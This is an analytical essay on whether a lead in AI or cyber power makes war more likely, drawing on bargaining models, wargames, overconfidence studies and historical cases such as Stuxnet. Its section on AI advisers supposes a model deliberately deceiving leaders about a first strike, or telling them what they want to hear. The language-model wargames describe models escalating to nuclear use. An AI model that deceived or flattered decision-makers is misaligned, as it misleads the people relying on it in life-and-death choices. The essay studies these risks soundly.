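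Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop the development of AGI. China and the United States have not openly attacked each other's data centres, even as AI has taken over a growing share of AI research. MAIM is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why states may sabotage each other's AI than as a dependable way to deter a race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it.

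### Whether a race invites an attack

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. The assumptions used to justify racing would therefore also give states a reason to attack whichever state was leading.

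Katzke and Futerman think an attack by the weaker side could be limited. An adversary might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not risk a full nuclear war in response. The attack would only have to destroy enough to remove the American lead. They call this a pre-emptive attack, but the usual term would be preventive.

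They allow that an adversary would not attack if it did not understand the importance of superintelligence, if the project remained secret, or if it believed it could win the race itself. They think the project would probably be too large to keep secret. The last exception best fits the situation in late 2026. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, and a state that close may prefer to compete. If the lag grew to years, this reason for restraint would disappear.

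An adversary that expects superintelligence to give its rival a decisive advantage may attack even if that expectation is wrong. But it would also have to believe that an attack could be large enough to work and small enough to avoid nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons why a threatened state might want to launch such an attack, but they are less convincing on whether it could expect one to be possible.

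They also argue that racing is a trust dilemma. Suppose each state scores mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and holding back alone at 1. Each then does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone scored 4 and mutual restraint 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to race whatever the other does. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In its model, cooperation brings the fastest economic growth, but both sides sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated interaction or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse.

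The two models differ on whether a state should want to win the race alone. Katzke and Futerman think it should not, because the winner might lose control of the AI, or whoever controlled it could gain enough power at home to end democracy. Leaders who dismiss those risks are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if their advisers take the risks seriously.

Trust may also become harder to maintain as AGI approaches. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models rivals that repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Each can punish cheating only if enough time remains before AGI arrives. Once both believe AGI is near, the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating, and promises to hold back are no longer credible.

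### Reasons to doubt a preventive war over AI

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that states afraid of a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars, but give several reasons why this may not happen with AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over computer research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues also cite researchers who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

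The weakest of these reasons is that leaders will not take the danger seriously. American think tanks now publish proposals for bombing Chinese data centres, and officials have seen AI find flaws in software their own agencies use. The risk of nuclear retaliation is a much stronger reason. In the bargaining example, B gains 0.1 more by attacking than by taking its best peaceful alternative, and almost any realistic risk of losing a city would outweigh that gain.

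Rendall and colleagues think even this obstacle might not prevent an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. States have also weighed such attacks without carrying them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

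A war might also begin over Taiwan. Its disputed status already raises fears of war between China and the United States, and its chip factories make the island more important to both. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Even if neither government decided to start a war over AI, fear of losing the race could make both less willing to compromise over the island.

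A declining state might choose dangerous measures short of an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker nuclear powers losing ground might let machines decide whether to launch their weapons, with the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent.

Researchers have used games to study these decisions because no real case exists. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about the U.S.-China race for AGI. Either country may attack parts of the other's AI industry with military force, cyberattacks or other means, to secure its lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. RAND uses the game to study when players choose such attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The report offers initial observations and hypotheses from early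 plays. Such plays can reveal routes to conflict that theorists have missed, but they cannot reliably estimate how often real governments would attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier set of RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during a crisis over advanced AI. How seriously they considered destabilising options depended on whether they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage. A government's willingness to attack may therefore change with its advisers' beliefs about AI, even if the actual capability gap stays the same.

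### Uncertainty or speed

Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about which part of the race to AGI is most dangerous. Sarah Kreps most fears the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. They may then assume the worst and arm against it, which alarms their rivals. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

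Kreps therefore argues that a faster race could be safer, provided governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and energy use. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions, a blockade or a military threat. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival conceals its own, and that AI systems could make errors or reinforce leaders' false assumptions.

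Brundage believes speed is itself dangerous, because companies and states take risks to get ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage notes that companies sometimes held back new models for many months around 2023, but outside testing in 2025 often lasted only days or weeks. Careless development gives rivals more reason to fear an accident. Brundage also warns that a state which thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

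Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress during 2026 has been closer to Brundage's forecast, so the uncertain period that Kreps fears may be shorter than expected. By Kreps's reasoning, a shorter period would be safer only if governments could also see what their rivals were doing, but the most advanced companies now keep some of their best models to themselves.

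The two arguments concern different causes of war. Better information could prevent a war that begins because B wrongly suspects A of having a secret project. It would not solve the commitment problem, because in the original example B attacks precisely because both states know what will happen. Doubt can even prevent war, since B waits if it is not sure enough that A's AI will work. A fast, open race would therefore make attacks based on false suspicions less likely, but it could make other attacks more likely if it became clear that one side was about to pull far ahead.

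## Why leaders overrate their advantage

A government that attacks out of fear may be wrong about how strong its rival will become. Leaders of a stronger state can make a similar mistake about their own strength, and start a war because they expect an easier victory than their real advantage allows.

When the gap is very large, leaders' mistakes are usually about how long the war will last, how much they will lose in it and what victory will be worth, and seldom about who would win. If a state's true chance of winning is 95%, its leaders can overrate it by at most five percentage points, but their other estimates can be much further off. In the bargaining example, suppose A holds half of a territory worth 100 and has a 95% chance of winning all of it. If A expects to lose 10 from the fighting, war looks worth 85, far more than the 50 it already has. If A actually loses 50, war is worth only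 45. If A loses only 10 but the fighting ruins half of the territory's value, war is worth less than 40.

### Theories of quick victory

In the Brookings commentary on AI and the risk of war, O'Hanlon argues that aggressors often attack because they think they have mastered a new technology before their enemy. AI could be especially tempting because it speeds up war and attacks on command networks. Leaders might see it as a way to kill or cut off an enemy government at the start of a war. O'Hanlon's cases support the claim about overconfidence better than the claim about technology.

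According to O'Hanlon, Germany's leaders believed in 1914 that their excellent railways and strong arms industry would let them defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. But France had railways too, and Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long. German leaders also feared that Russia's growing army and rail network would soon make their war plan useless. Preventive war therefore explains the case at least as well as faith in railways and arms does.

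In 2003 the Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make the war in Iraq easy, and American forces did reach Baghdad in about three weeks. The weapons worked as expected against the Iraqi army, but they could not be used to govern the country afterwards. The administration was right about the gap in military power but wrongly assumed that winning battles would decide the outcome of the war.

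O'Hanlon suggests that Vladimir Putin expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to be almost as easy as its seizure of Crimea in 2014. Hitler made a similar mistake in 1941, when he sent troops into the Soviet Union without winter coats after quickly defeating France. In both cases an earlier easy victory probably did more than any new technology to convince the leader that the next war would be easy. A state that has just won quickly with AI might therefore be more dangerous than one that has only built it.

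Overconfidence does not explain every reckless attack. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, calls overconfidence one of the most important biases in judgement, but names loss aversion as a cause of Japan's decision to go to war in 1941.

### The wars missing from the list

O'Hanlon admits that rapid victories sometimes happen, such as the fall of France and the seizure of Crimea. To find out whether faith in new technology usually misleads leaders, one would have to count these successes as well as the failures. The count would also have to include the times leaders considered an attack but decided against it as too risky, which historians write much less about.

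Studying only the wars that happened can make leaders look biased when they are not. For example, many governments might each have a 60% chance of winning a war, with a third of them estimating that chance at 40%, a third at 60% and a third at 80%. Their estimates are right on average. But if governments attack only when they think their chance is above 75%, only those that estimated 80% will attack, and 60% of them will win. A historian who studied only these wars would conclude that leaders overrate their chances by 20 percentage points.

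The same arithmetic gives a reason to worry about AI even if leaders are unbiased. If the governments could measure their power better, so that their estimates ran from 50% to 70%, none would attack. AI and cyber power are harder to measure than tanks, so estimates will probably vary more widely, and more governments will attack by mistake.

### How sure officials are

There is also direct evidence of bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. All were attending military colleges, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

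Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and 96% of participants would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything. They were also more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one. Friedman thinks this tendency may help explain why both sides in a war can overestimate their chances and why governments exaggerate threats.

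An error of that size could easily start a war. Suppose a territory is worth 100, A holds half of it, and A would lose 10 by fighting. If A's advisers put its chance of winning the whole territory at 90%, war looks worth 80. If the real chance is 57%, war is worth 47, less than the 50 A already has.

These were quick survey answers, however, and officials take more care over real decisions. People also tend to look more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, so the exact figures depend on which statements the surveys included. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious. But leaders do not always ask for careful analysis. According to Friedman, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily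 stabilise the country.

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested whether overconfident people are more aggressive. About 200 volunteers played a computer game in pairs, each leading an imaginary country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, the volunteers predicted their rank among all the players. On average, they placed themselves well above the middle, where accurate predictions would have averaged out. Those who attacked without provocation had predicted higher ranks than those who did not, and the players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

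The experiment links confidence to attack but does not prove that one causes the other. The researchers measured confidence instead of assigning it at random, so some people may have expected to do well because they already meant to attack.

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, suggest that overconfidence survives despite its harms because it can help states persist longer, bluff better and seize risky opportunities that others pass up. In their computer model of competing states, overconfident states did better over time than states that judged their strength accurately. Politics may also reward overconfident leaders, since voters and parties remember the gambles that succeeded. But a state in the model can survive several lost wars, which makes the model a poor guide to a crisis between nuclear powers.

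### When two sides disagree about their strength

One state's overconfidence need not lead to war if its rival shares its view of their relative strength, because the rival will give way. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in his 1973 book on the causes of war that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, and end when the fighting has made them agree. Dominic Johnson notes in *Overconfidence and War* that opponents rarely go to war without thinking they can win, so one of them must be wrong. Small disagreements do not prevent a settlement in the bargaining example, where it becomes impossible only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120%.

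Cyber and AI power make governments more likely to disagree about who would win a war, because each knows its own secret tools but not its rival's. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and each has secretly broken into the other's air-defence network. If both tools work, they cancel out and the odds are still even. But each government knows only about its own tool, so it raises its estimate of its chances of winning from 50% to 65%. The two estimates then add up to 130%, and no division of the disputed territory satisfies both.

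States also have little experience to learn from. Before 1914, European generals could study earlier wars fought with railways and modern rifles. No two advanced states have fought a war in which both relied heavily on AI, and test scores do not measure how well a model would work against an enemy trying to deceive it. A government can choose whichever measure makes it look strongest, such as chips, model quality or the number of drones its factories can build.

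In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested how people react when they do not know how strong a rival's AI is. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power. The organisers randomly split them into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other learned that the rival had AI but not how far it had built AI into its armed forces and government. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the organisers had scripted to become steadily more aggressive.

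The missing information did not significantly affect how the players handled the initial crisis or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Over 60% of players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions. After the rival launched large conventional strikes, however, the players who did not know its AI capabilities retaliated significantly harder. Some of them argued that a strong blow would make up for what they did not know.

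The CSIS games give Blainey limited support, because uncertainty made the conflict more violent but did not start it. With 29 players, CSIS could have missed a small or moderate effect. The games also varied what players knew about their rival, not which side was ahead, so they cannot show whether an AI lead makes people overconfident.

### Believing too much or too little in AI

Beliefs about a technology also change as it matures. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, divides this change into three periods. At first, people expect more from the technology than it can do. After some disappointments, they trust it too little, even though it keeps improving. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

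In Horowitz's account, the early period is the most dangerous because leaders who believed AI let them see everything their enemy was doing might take chances in a crisis. People who use automated systems already show automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine over better evidence. In one experiment Horowitz cites, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people without one, because they missed problems the aid did not report and followed its advice when other instruments showed it was wrong.

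Leaders' initial distrust of a new technology can also get people killed. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to faster breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. A government that similarly dismissed a rival's AI would overestimate how well it would do in a war.

One state may also be in a period of enthusiasm about AI while its rival is in a period of doubt. Suppose A, which has the better AI, has a 70% chance of winning a war. A's leaders put the chance at 85%. B's leaders think the technology is mostly hype and give themselves 40%. The estimates are off by only 15 and 10 points, but they add up to 125%, and the two sides can no longer agree on the settlement that accurate estimates would have allowed.

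Horowitz admits that not every technology goes through these periods, and that there is little evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces. Different uses of AI also mature at different speeds. A government may by now judge AI's programming ability realistically but still expect far too much of AI in war, where the government gets much less practice using it.

### AI as an adviser

Leaders may also overrate their advantage because of bad advice from an AI. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues that an AI adviser could convince leaders in a crisis that a first strike would destroy more of an enemy's nuclear forces than it really would. This danger could remain even with better models. They would make fewer ordinary mistakes, but their wrong advice would be more persuasive, and a model might deliberately deceive its users.

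Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry more about how people see AI systems. Leaders who mistake fluent answers for careful human judgement may stop looking for a system's limits. They may also feel less responsible for a war that an AI recommended. Erskine and Miller expect AI to contribute directly to decisions about going to war, since intelligence agencies already use it to collect and analyse the information that leaders receive.

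Weisiger argues that even the best AI cannot foresee an enemy's random choices. Some of its advice will therefore rest on guesses, and a leader who receives a precise probability may not notice that it is partly a guess.

Tong Zhao of Princeton, quoted by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, says that major powers use AI in wargames but that its role in real military decisions is unclear. Zhao expects commanders to rely on AI advice most when they have very little time, which is also when they are least able to check it.

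### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have let language models lead countries in wargames to learn what kind of advice AI might give. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

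Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two unequal nuclear powers. One power had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. When a model took nuclear steps, there was a small chance that an accident would make its action more extreme, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident. Payne explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that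 the aim was to understand why the models acted as they did, as well as what they chose.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95%), and 76% escalated to threats against cities. Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice through accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Nuclear threats and strikes made the rival step back only a quarter of the time.

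| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Nuclear superiority brought little benefit in Payne's games between AI models. The state with more warheads was also the designated aggressor in every game, yet it won only 10 of the 18 games between different models. Payne points to GPT-5.2, which lost every game without a deadline because its opponents had learned to predict its restraint. When it faced certain defeat at a deadline, it used nuclear weapons and usually won. Payne concludes that superior weapons give a state no leverage if its rivals believe it will not use them.

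Superiority could also mislead the side that had it. In two games, a model expected its advantage to make its rival give in, but the advantage gave the desperate rival a reason to gamble. In the last turns of one, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons because it feared Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into an all-out attack. In the other, Claude was close to victory and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, then lost after GPT-5.2 threatened its cities.

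The games are much weaker evidence that a capability gap causes aggression. Payne ran no games with equal forces for comparison, and each state was stronger in one kind of weapon and weaker in the other. The rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that chose the more extreme action. Threats against cities counted in full only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. In one of the seven scenarios, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports that Payne did not use the companies' best models, and the three he did use are now well out of date.

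League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different results from a game in which AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. Two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, were in a military crisis over their border. They avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. The game ended in nuclear strikes only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

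An ambitious goal made Red aggressive here, but a larger arsenal did not. League and Dawson played each version only a few times, so they cannot rule out other explanations. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, for example, think models escalate because their training texts contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. If the goal matters most, a leader who asks an AI how to win may get much more dangerous advice than one who asks what to do.

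### From players to heads of government

Unlike all these players, a head of government risks real lives and can lose office or go to prison for failing. Leaders can also wait, consult allies or leave a dispute unresolved for years, whereas games with human players strongly encourage people to act, as League and Dawson note. The share of players who attack or use nuclear weapons is therefore almost no guide to how often real governments would.

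Leaders might also be more overconfident than the volunteers. Many reached office by taking risks that paid off, and their advisers may hesitate to contradict them. Experienced officials are better substitutes for leaders than students are, but they advise on such decisions more often than they make them.

Comparisons within a game are more useful than the raw rates. If researchers assign players at random and change only one thing, as CSIS did and as Schneider and colleagues did in their cyber-nuclear wargame, that change probably caused any difference in behaviour. The difference may still disappear when the stakes are real. With AI players, researchers can repeat a game thousands of times, but they learn mainly about the models. According to Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, a language model that also acts as referee determines both what a player attempts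 and what happens as a result. Matlin argues that governments should not base plans or policy on such games without documented, auditable evidence that this is safe. For now, the games are best used to find out how AI advisers fail.

### What better forecasts could do

If misjudgement causes wars, better judgement should prevent some of them. In one of Friedman's experiments, two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. Horowitz also recommends training, because people who understand an AI system's limits are less likely to trust it blindly. Governments could also ask their advisers for numerical estimates and check them against what happens, which most governments do not do. An AI could help by comparing a war plan with hundreds of earlier ones or by arguing the enemy's side, as long as nobody rewarded it for agreeing with its user.

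Accurate forecasts would help most if both sides had them. When A thought its chance of winning was 85% and B thought its own was 40%, no deal was possible. If both learned that A's real chance was 70%, they could agree on any division that gave A between 60 and 80. But each government would base its forecast partly on secrets it would not share, so two excellent forecasting systems could still produce different forecasts. If only A's forecast improved, B might go on resisting demands it would do better to accept.

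Better forecasts can also reveal opportunities. Suppose A holds half the territory and believes it has a 55% chance of winning, so it sees no reason to fight. If an accurate forecast puts the chance at 80%, war is worth 70 to A, and it will demand at least 20 more. If B has the same forecast, it will probably give way. The two states would avoid a war, but A would have a new reason to threaten B.

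## What past wars and recent operations show

A government that knows how strong it is may still decide not to attack. Researchers have compared pairs of states over two centuries to find out how often superiority leads to conflict, though nearly all of that record predates military AI. A few recent operations involved a large cyber or AI lead, but governments keep many of the details secret.

### Pairs of states since 1816

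In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to see which went to war. After controlling for several factors at once, he found that war was more likely when, in order of importance, the two states were neighbours, had no alliance, had less advanced economies, were not democracies, were not overwhelmingly unequal in power, and included a major power. A very large gap in power thus made war less likely, but four other conditions mattered more.

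*The Balance of Power and War* repeats this kind of test with data from 1816 to 2014 and indicates roughly how large the effect is. It measures a state's power by its share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and city dwellers. It then estimates how likely one state is to start a militarised confrontation with another, whether or not the confrontation becomes a war.

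By its estimates, a state ten times as powerful as its opponent has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation than one of equal strength. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23. If a state of equal strength had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a confrontation in a given year, a tenfold advantage would raise that to about 1.2 in 10,000.

When the same exercise ignores who started each confrontation, it finds fewer of them between unequal states than between equal ones. It leaves this puzzle unsolved, but both results could be true. Suppose researchers observed 1,000 equal pairs and 1,000 unequal pairs for a year and found this:

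| Pairs of states | Confrontations that A started | Confrontations that B started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally strong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A much stronger than B | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Superiority makes the stronger state, A, slightly more aggressive here, but it makes the weaker state, B, much more careful, so their total aggression falls. A finding that unequal pairs of states are more peaceful is therefore compatible with the claim that superiority makes the stronger state more aggressive.

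*Gravitating toward War* (Hegre, 2008) finds that a one-sided increase in power raises the risk of conflict. A country that grows stronger usually becomes more unequal to its neighbours, which is associated with less conflict, but it also has more ability and more reason to get involved in disputes, and this second effect is larger.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) notes that scholars still disagree about whether an even balance of power or a large imbalance is more dangerous. It argues that many studies don't account for the strength armies lose as they move away from home. A country may be far stronger than another on paper but barely able to reach it. Distance weakens cyber operations much less, so they allow hostile acts between countries that could hardly have fought each other before.

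One possible reason for the disagreement is that most pairs of states have nothing to fight about. *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* (Beck, King and Zeng) suggests that the causes of conflict have tiny effects on most pairs but large, stable effects on pairs already likely to fight. If this is right, a lead in AI would have almost no effect on relations between the United States and Portugal, but might greatly affect relations between the United States and Iran.

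The effect of power may also depend on what each side already has, as Powell's model implies. William Reed and three colleagues tested this in *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008) and found that conflict became more likely as the distribution of power diverged from the distribution of benefits.

Technology that favours the attacker has not consistently led to more wars either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds that war seems to have been less frequent when attackers had larger advantages, as in the unusually peaceful nineteenth century. One possible reason is that easier conquest persuades weak states to give in before a war begins.

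### Conquests without a war

Statistics on war leave out weak states that give in. In 1940 the Soviet Union took over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had accepted Soviet bases the year before and did not fight. Finland refused similar demands, and the Soviet Union invaded it. Data on wars include the invasion of Finland but count the Baltic states as having stayed at peace with the Soviet Union.

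This omission can make superiority look safer than it is. Suppose 100 disputes between equal states lead to ten wars and no surrenders, while 100 disputes between a strong state and a weak one lead to five wars and 40 surrenders under threat. A researcher who counts only wars will conclude that the unequal disputes were half as dangerous. Adding the surrenders under threat gives 45 acts of aggression in the unequal disputes, compared with ten in the equal ones.

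Nobody knows how many such surrenders there have been, because a weak government may give way before anyone makes a public threat, and Sechser's data cover only explicit threats. The statistics are fairly good evidence that a large power advantage does not make war between two states more common, but they are poor evidence about coercion and almost no evidence about secret sabotage.

### The strongest state after 1989

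The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with far more military power than any other state. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that this would keep the peace, because no other state could hope to defeat the United States and most would choose to side with it. But Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* that the United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. It was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years make up less than a tenth of American history but include more than a quarter of the country's time at war.

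Monteiro compares this with earlier periods by counting "great-power years". A year in which six great powers existed counts as six. The last column of this table instead divides his count of wars by the number of calendar years:

| Period | Great powers | Share of great-power years at war | New wars per great-power year | New wars per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
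| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

After 1989, the dominant state was at war much more often than earlier great powers had been. But wars involving great powers were no more common worldwide than before 1945, because there were more great powers to start them then. No great powers fought each other after 1989. Wohlforth was therefore right about the most destructive kind of war, and Monteiro about the danger to weaker states.

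Monteiro attributes the change to the loss of protectors. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could turn to the other, and the quarrel became a confrontation between the superpowers. After 1989, such a state faced the United States alone. If it was unsure what the United States intended, it might try to build stronger weapons, which could provoke the attack it feared. States with nuclear weapons could still deter an American attack, so the targets were weaker states without nuclear weapons.

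This evidence comes from one country and four wars. Eleven of the 13 years at war were in Afghanistan and Iraq, after al-Qaeda attacked the United States in 2001, and no theory about the balance of power predicts those attacks. Monteiro thinks the period is too short to test his argument. The number of years at war also depends on how long the wars lasted, not just on how readily the United States started them.

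### How often the stronger side loses

Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won almost 30% of them, and its share of victories grew over time. The sample includes colonial and civil wars as well as wars between states.

The gap in these wars was sometimes smaller than "five to one" suggests. Arreguín-Toft measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the result for the stronger side because it had other commitments. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent would just reach the five-to-one threshold. He also counted stalemates as defeats for the stronger side, so in some of its victories the weaker side only survived.

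Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces or to stop them in open battle. An indirect strategy, such as guerrilla warfare or the bombing of civilians, aims to break the enemy's will. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When one side used a direct strategy and the other an indirect one, the weaker side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted almost five years on average instead of less than three.

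However, the approaches differed in only 22 wars and matched in 151, according to a French Ministry of Defence reading note (2013) on Arreguín-Toft's later book. The percentages imply that the weaker side won about 14 of the 22 and 35 of the 151. More than two-thirds of its victories therefore came in wars that it should have lost according to the theory. Choosing a different approach seems to help the weaker side, but it can't be the main reason it wins.

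Arreguín-Toft's account of leaders' expectations may matter more for AI. He argues that leaders with overwhelming power expect victory to be certain and fast. When the war drags on, they must escalate or look incompetent, and domestic pressure to withdraw grows. In Vietnam, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam by his measure. They won most of the large battles and, in his view, had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but the war went on for four more years. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's reports indicated that the targets destroyed in the main bombing campaign had no military value.

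The stronger side started most of these wars. By another scholar's count, the weaker side started only eleven of the wars that Arreguín-Toft included. This fits the earlier argument that a state already far behind has little to gain from striking first.

### Stuxnet

Past wars provide evidence about superiority in general. To learn about cyber and AI leads in particular, we have to examine each recent operation for whether the lead affected the decision to attack or only how the attacker fought, whether it had the effect the attacker expected, and what the weaker side could still do.

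Stuxnet is the clearest case of a cyber lead that influenced the decision to attack. The program took control of the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz and changed how fast they spun until some of them broke, while showing operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. Few states could have built such a program at the time, and this kind of sabotage would have been impossible without it.

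The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials wanted, among other things, to convince Israel it did not need to bomb the plant. If so, the cyber lead made sabotage more likely and war less likely. But neither government has acknowledged the operation, so this account of its purpose depends on unnamed officials who had reason to present the sabotage as an alternative to war.

Stuxnet did limited damage. Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran also expanded its cyber forces, and its hackers later flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. Axelrod and Iliev connect the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco with Iran's wish to retaliate for the sabotage. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and a negotiated agreement in 2015 limited it for a while, but the dispute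 remained and led to war ten years later.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Before 2022 Ukraine looked like the state most exposed to a cyberattack. Russian hackers had cut off electricity there in 2015 and 2016, and many analysts expected them to cripple the country at the start of an invasion. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including some used by the Ukrainian army. Other hackers released programs that erased data on government computers.

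These attacks caused disruption but did not stop Ukraine's government from communicating or its army from defending Kyiv. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that many researchers found the effects less decisive than they had expected. It also describes a more successful attack later in 2022, when the Russian military hackers known as Sandworm cut power during missile strikes and then erased data to add to the damage.

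According to RUSI, the effects were limited because an army already at war can simply bomb a power station. A missile is more likely to work than an intrusion, and the damage takes longer to repair. Cyber operations are more useful for studying targets in advance and causing confusion in the first hours of a war. A cyber lead is therefore most useful to a state planning a surprise attack and becomes less useful as the war continues.

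There is no public evidence that Russia's cyber forces led it to invade Ukraine in 2022. Putin had broader reasons to expect an easy victory, including the quick seizure of Crimea in 2014, and he seems to have misjudged Ukraine's willingness to fight much more than its computer security.

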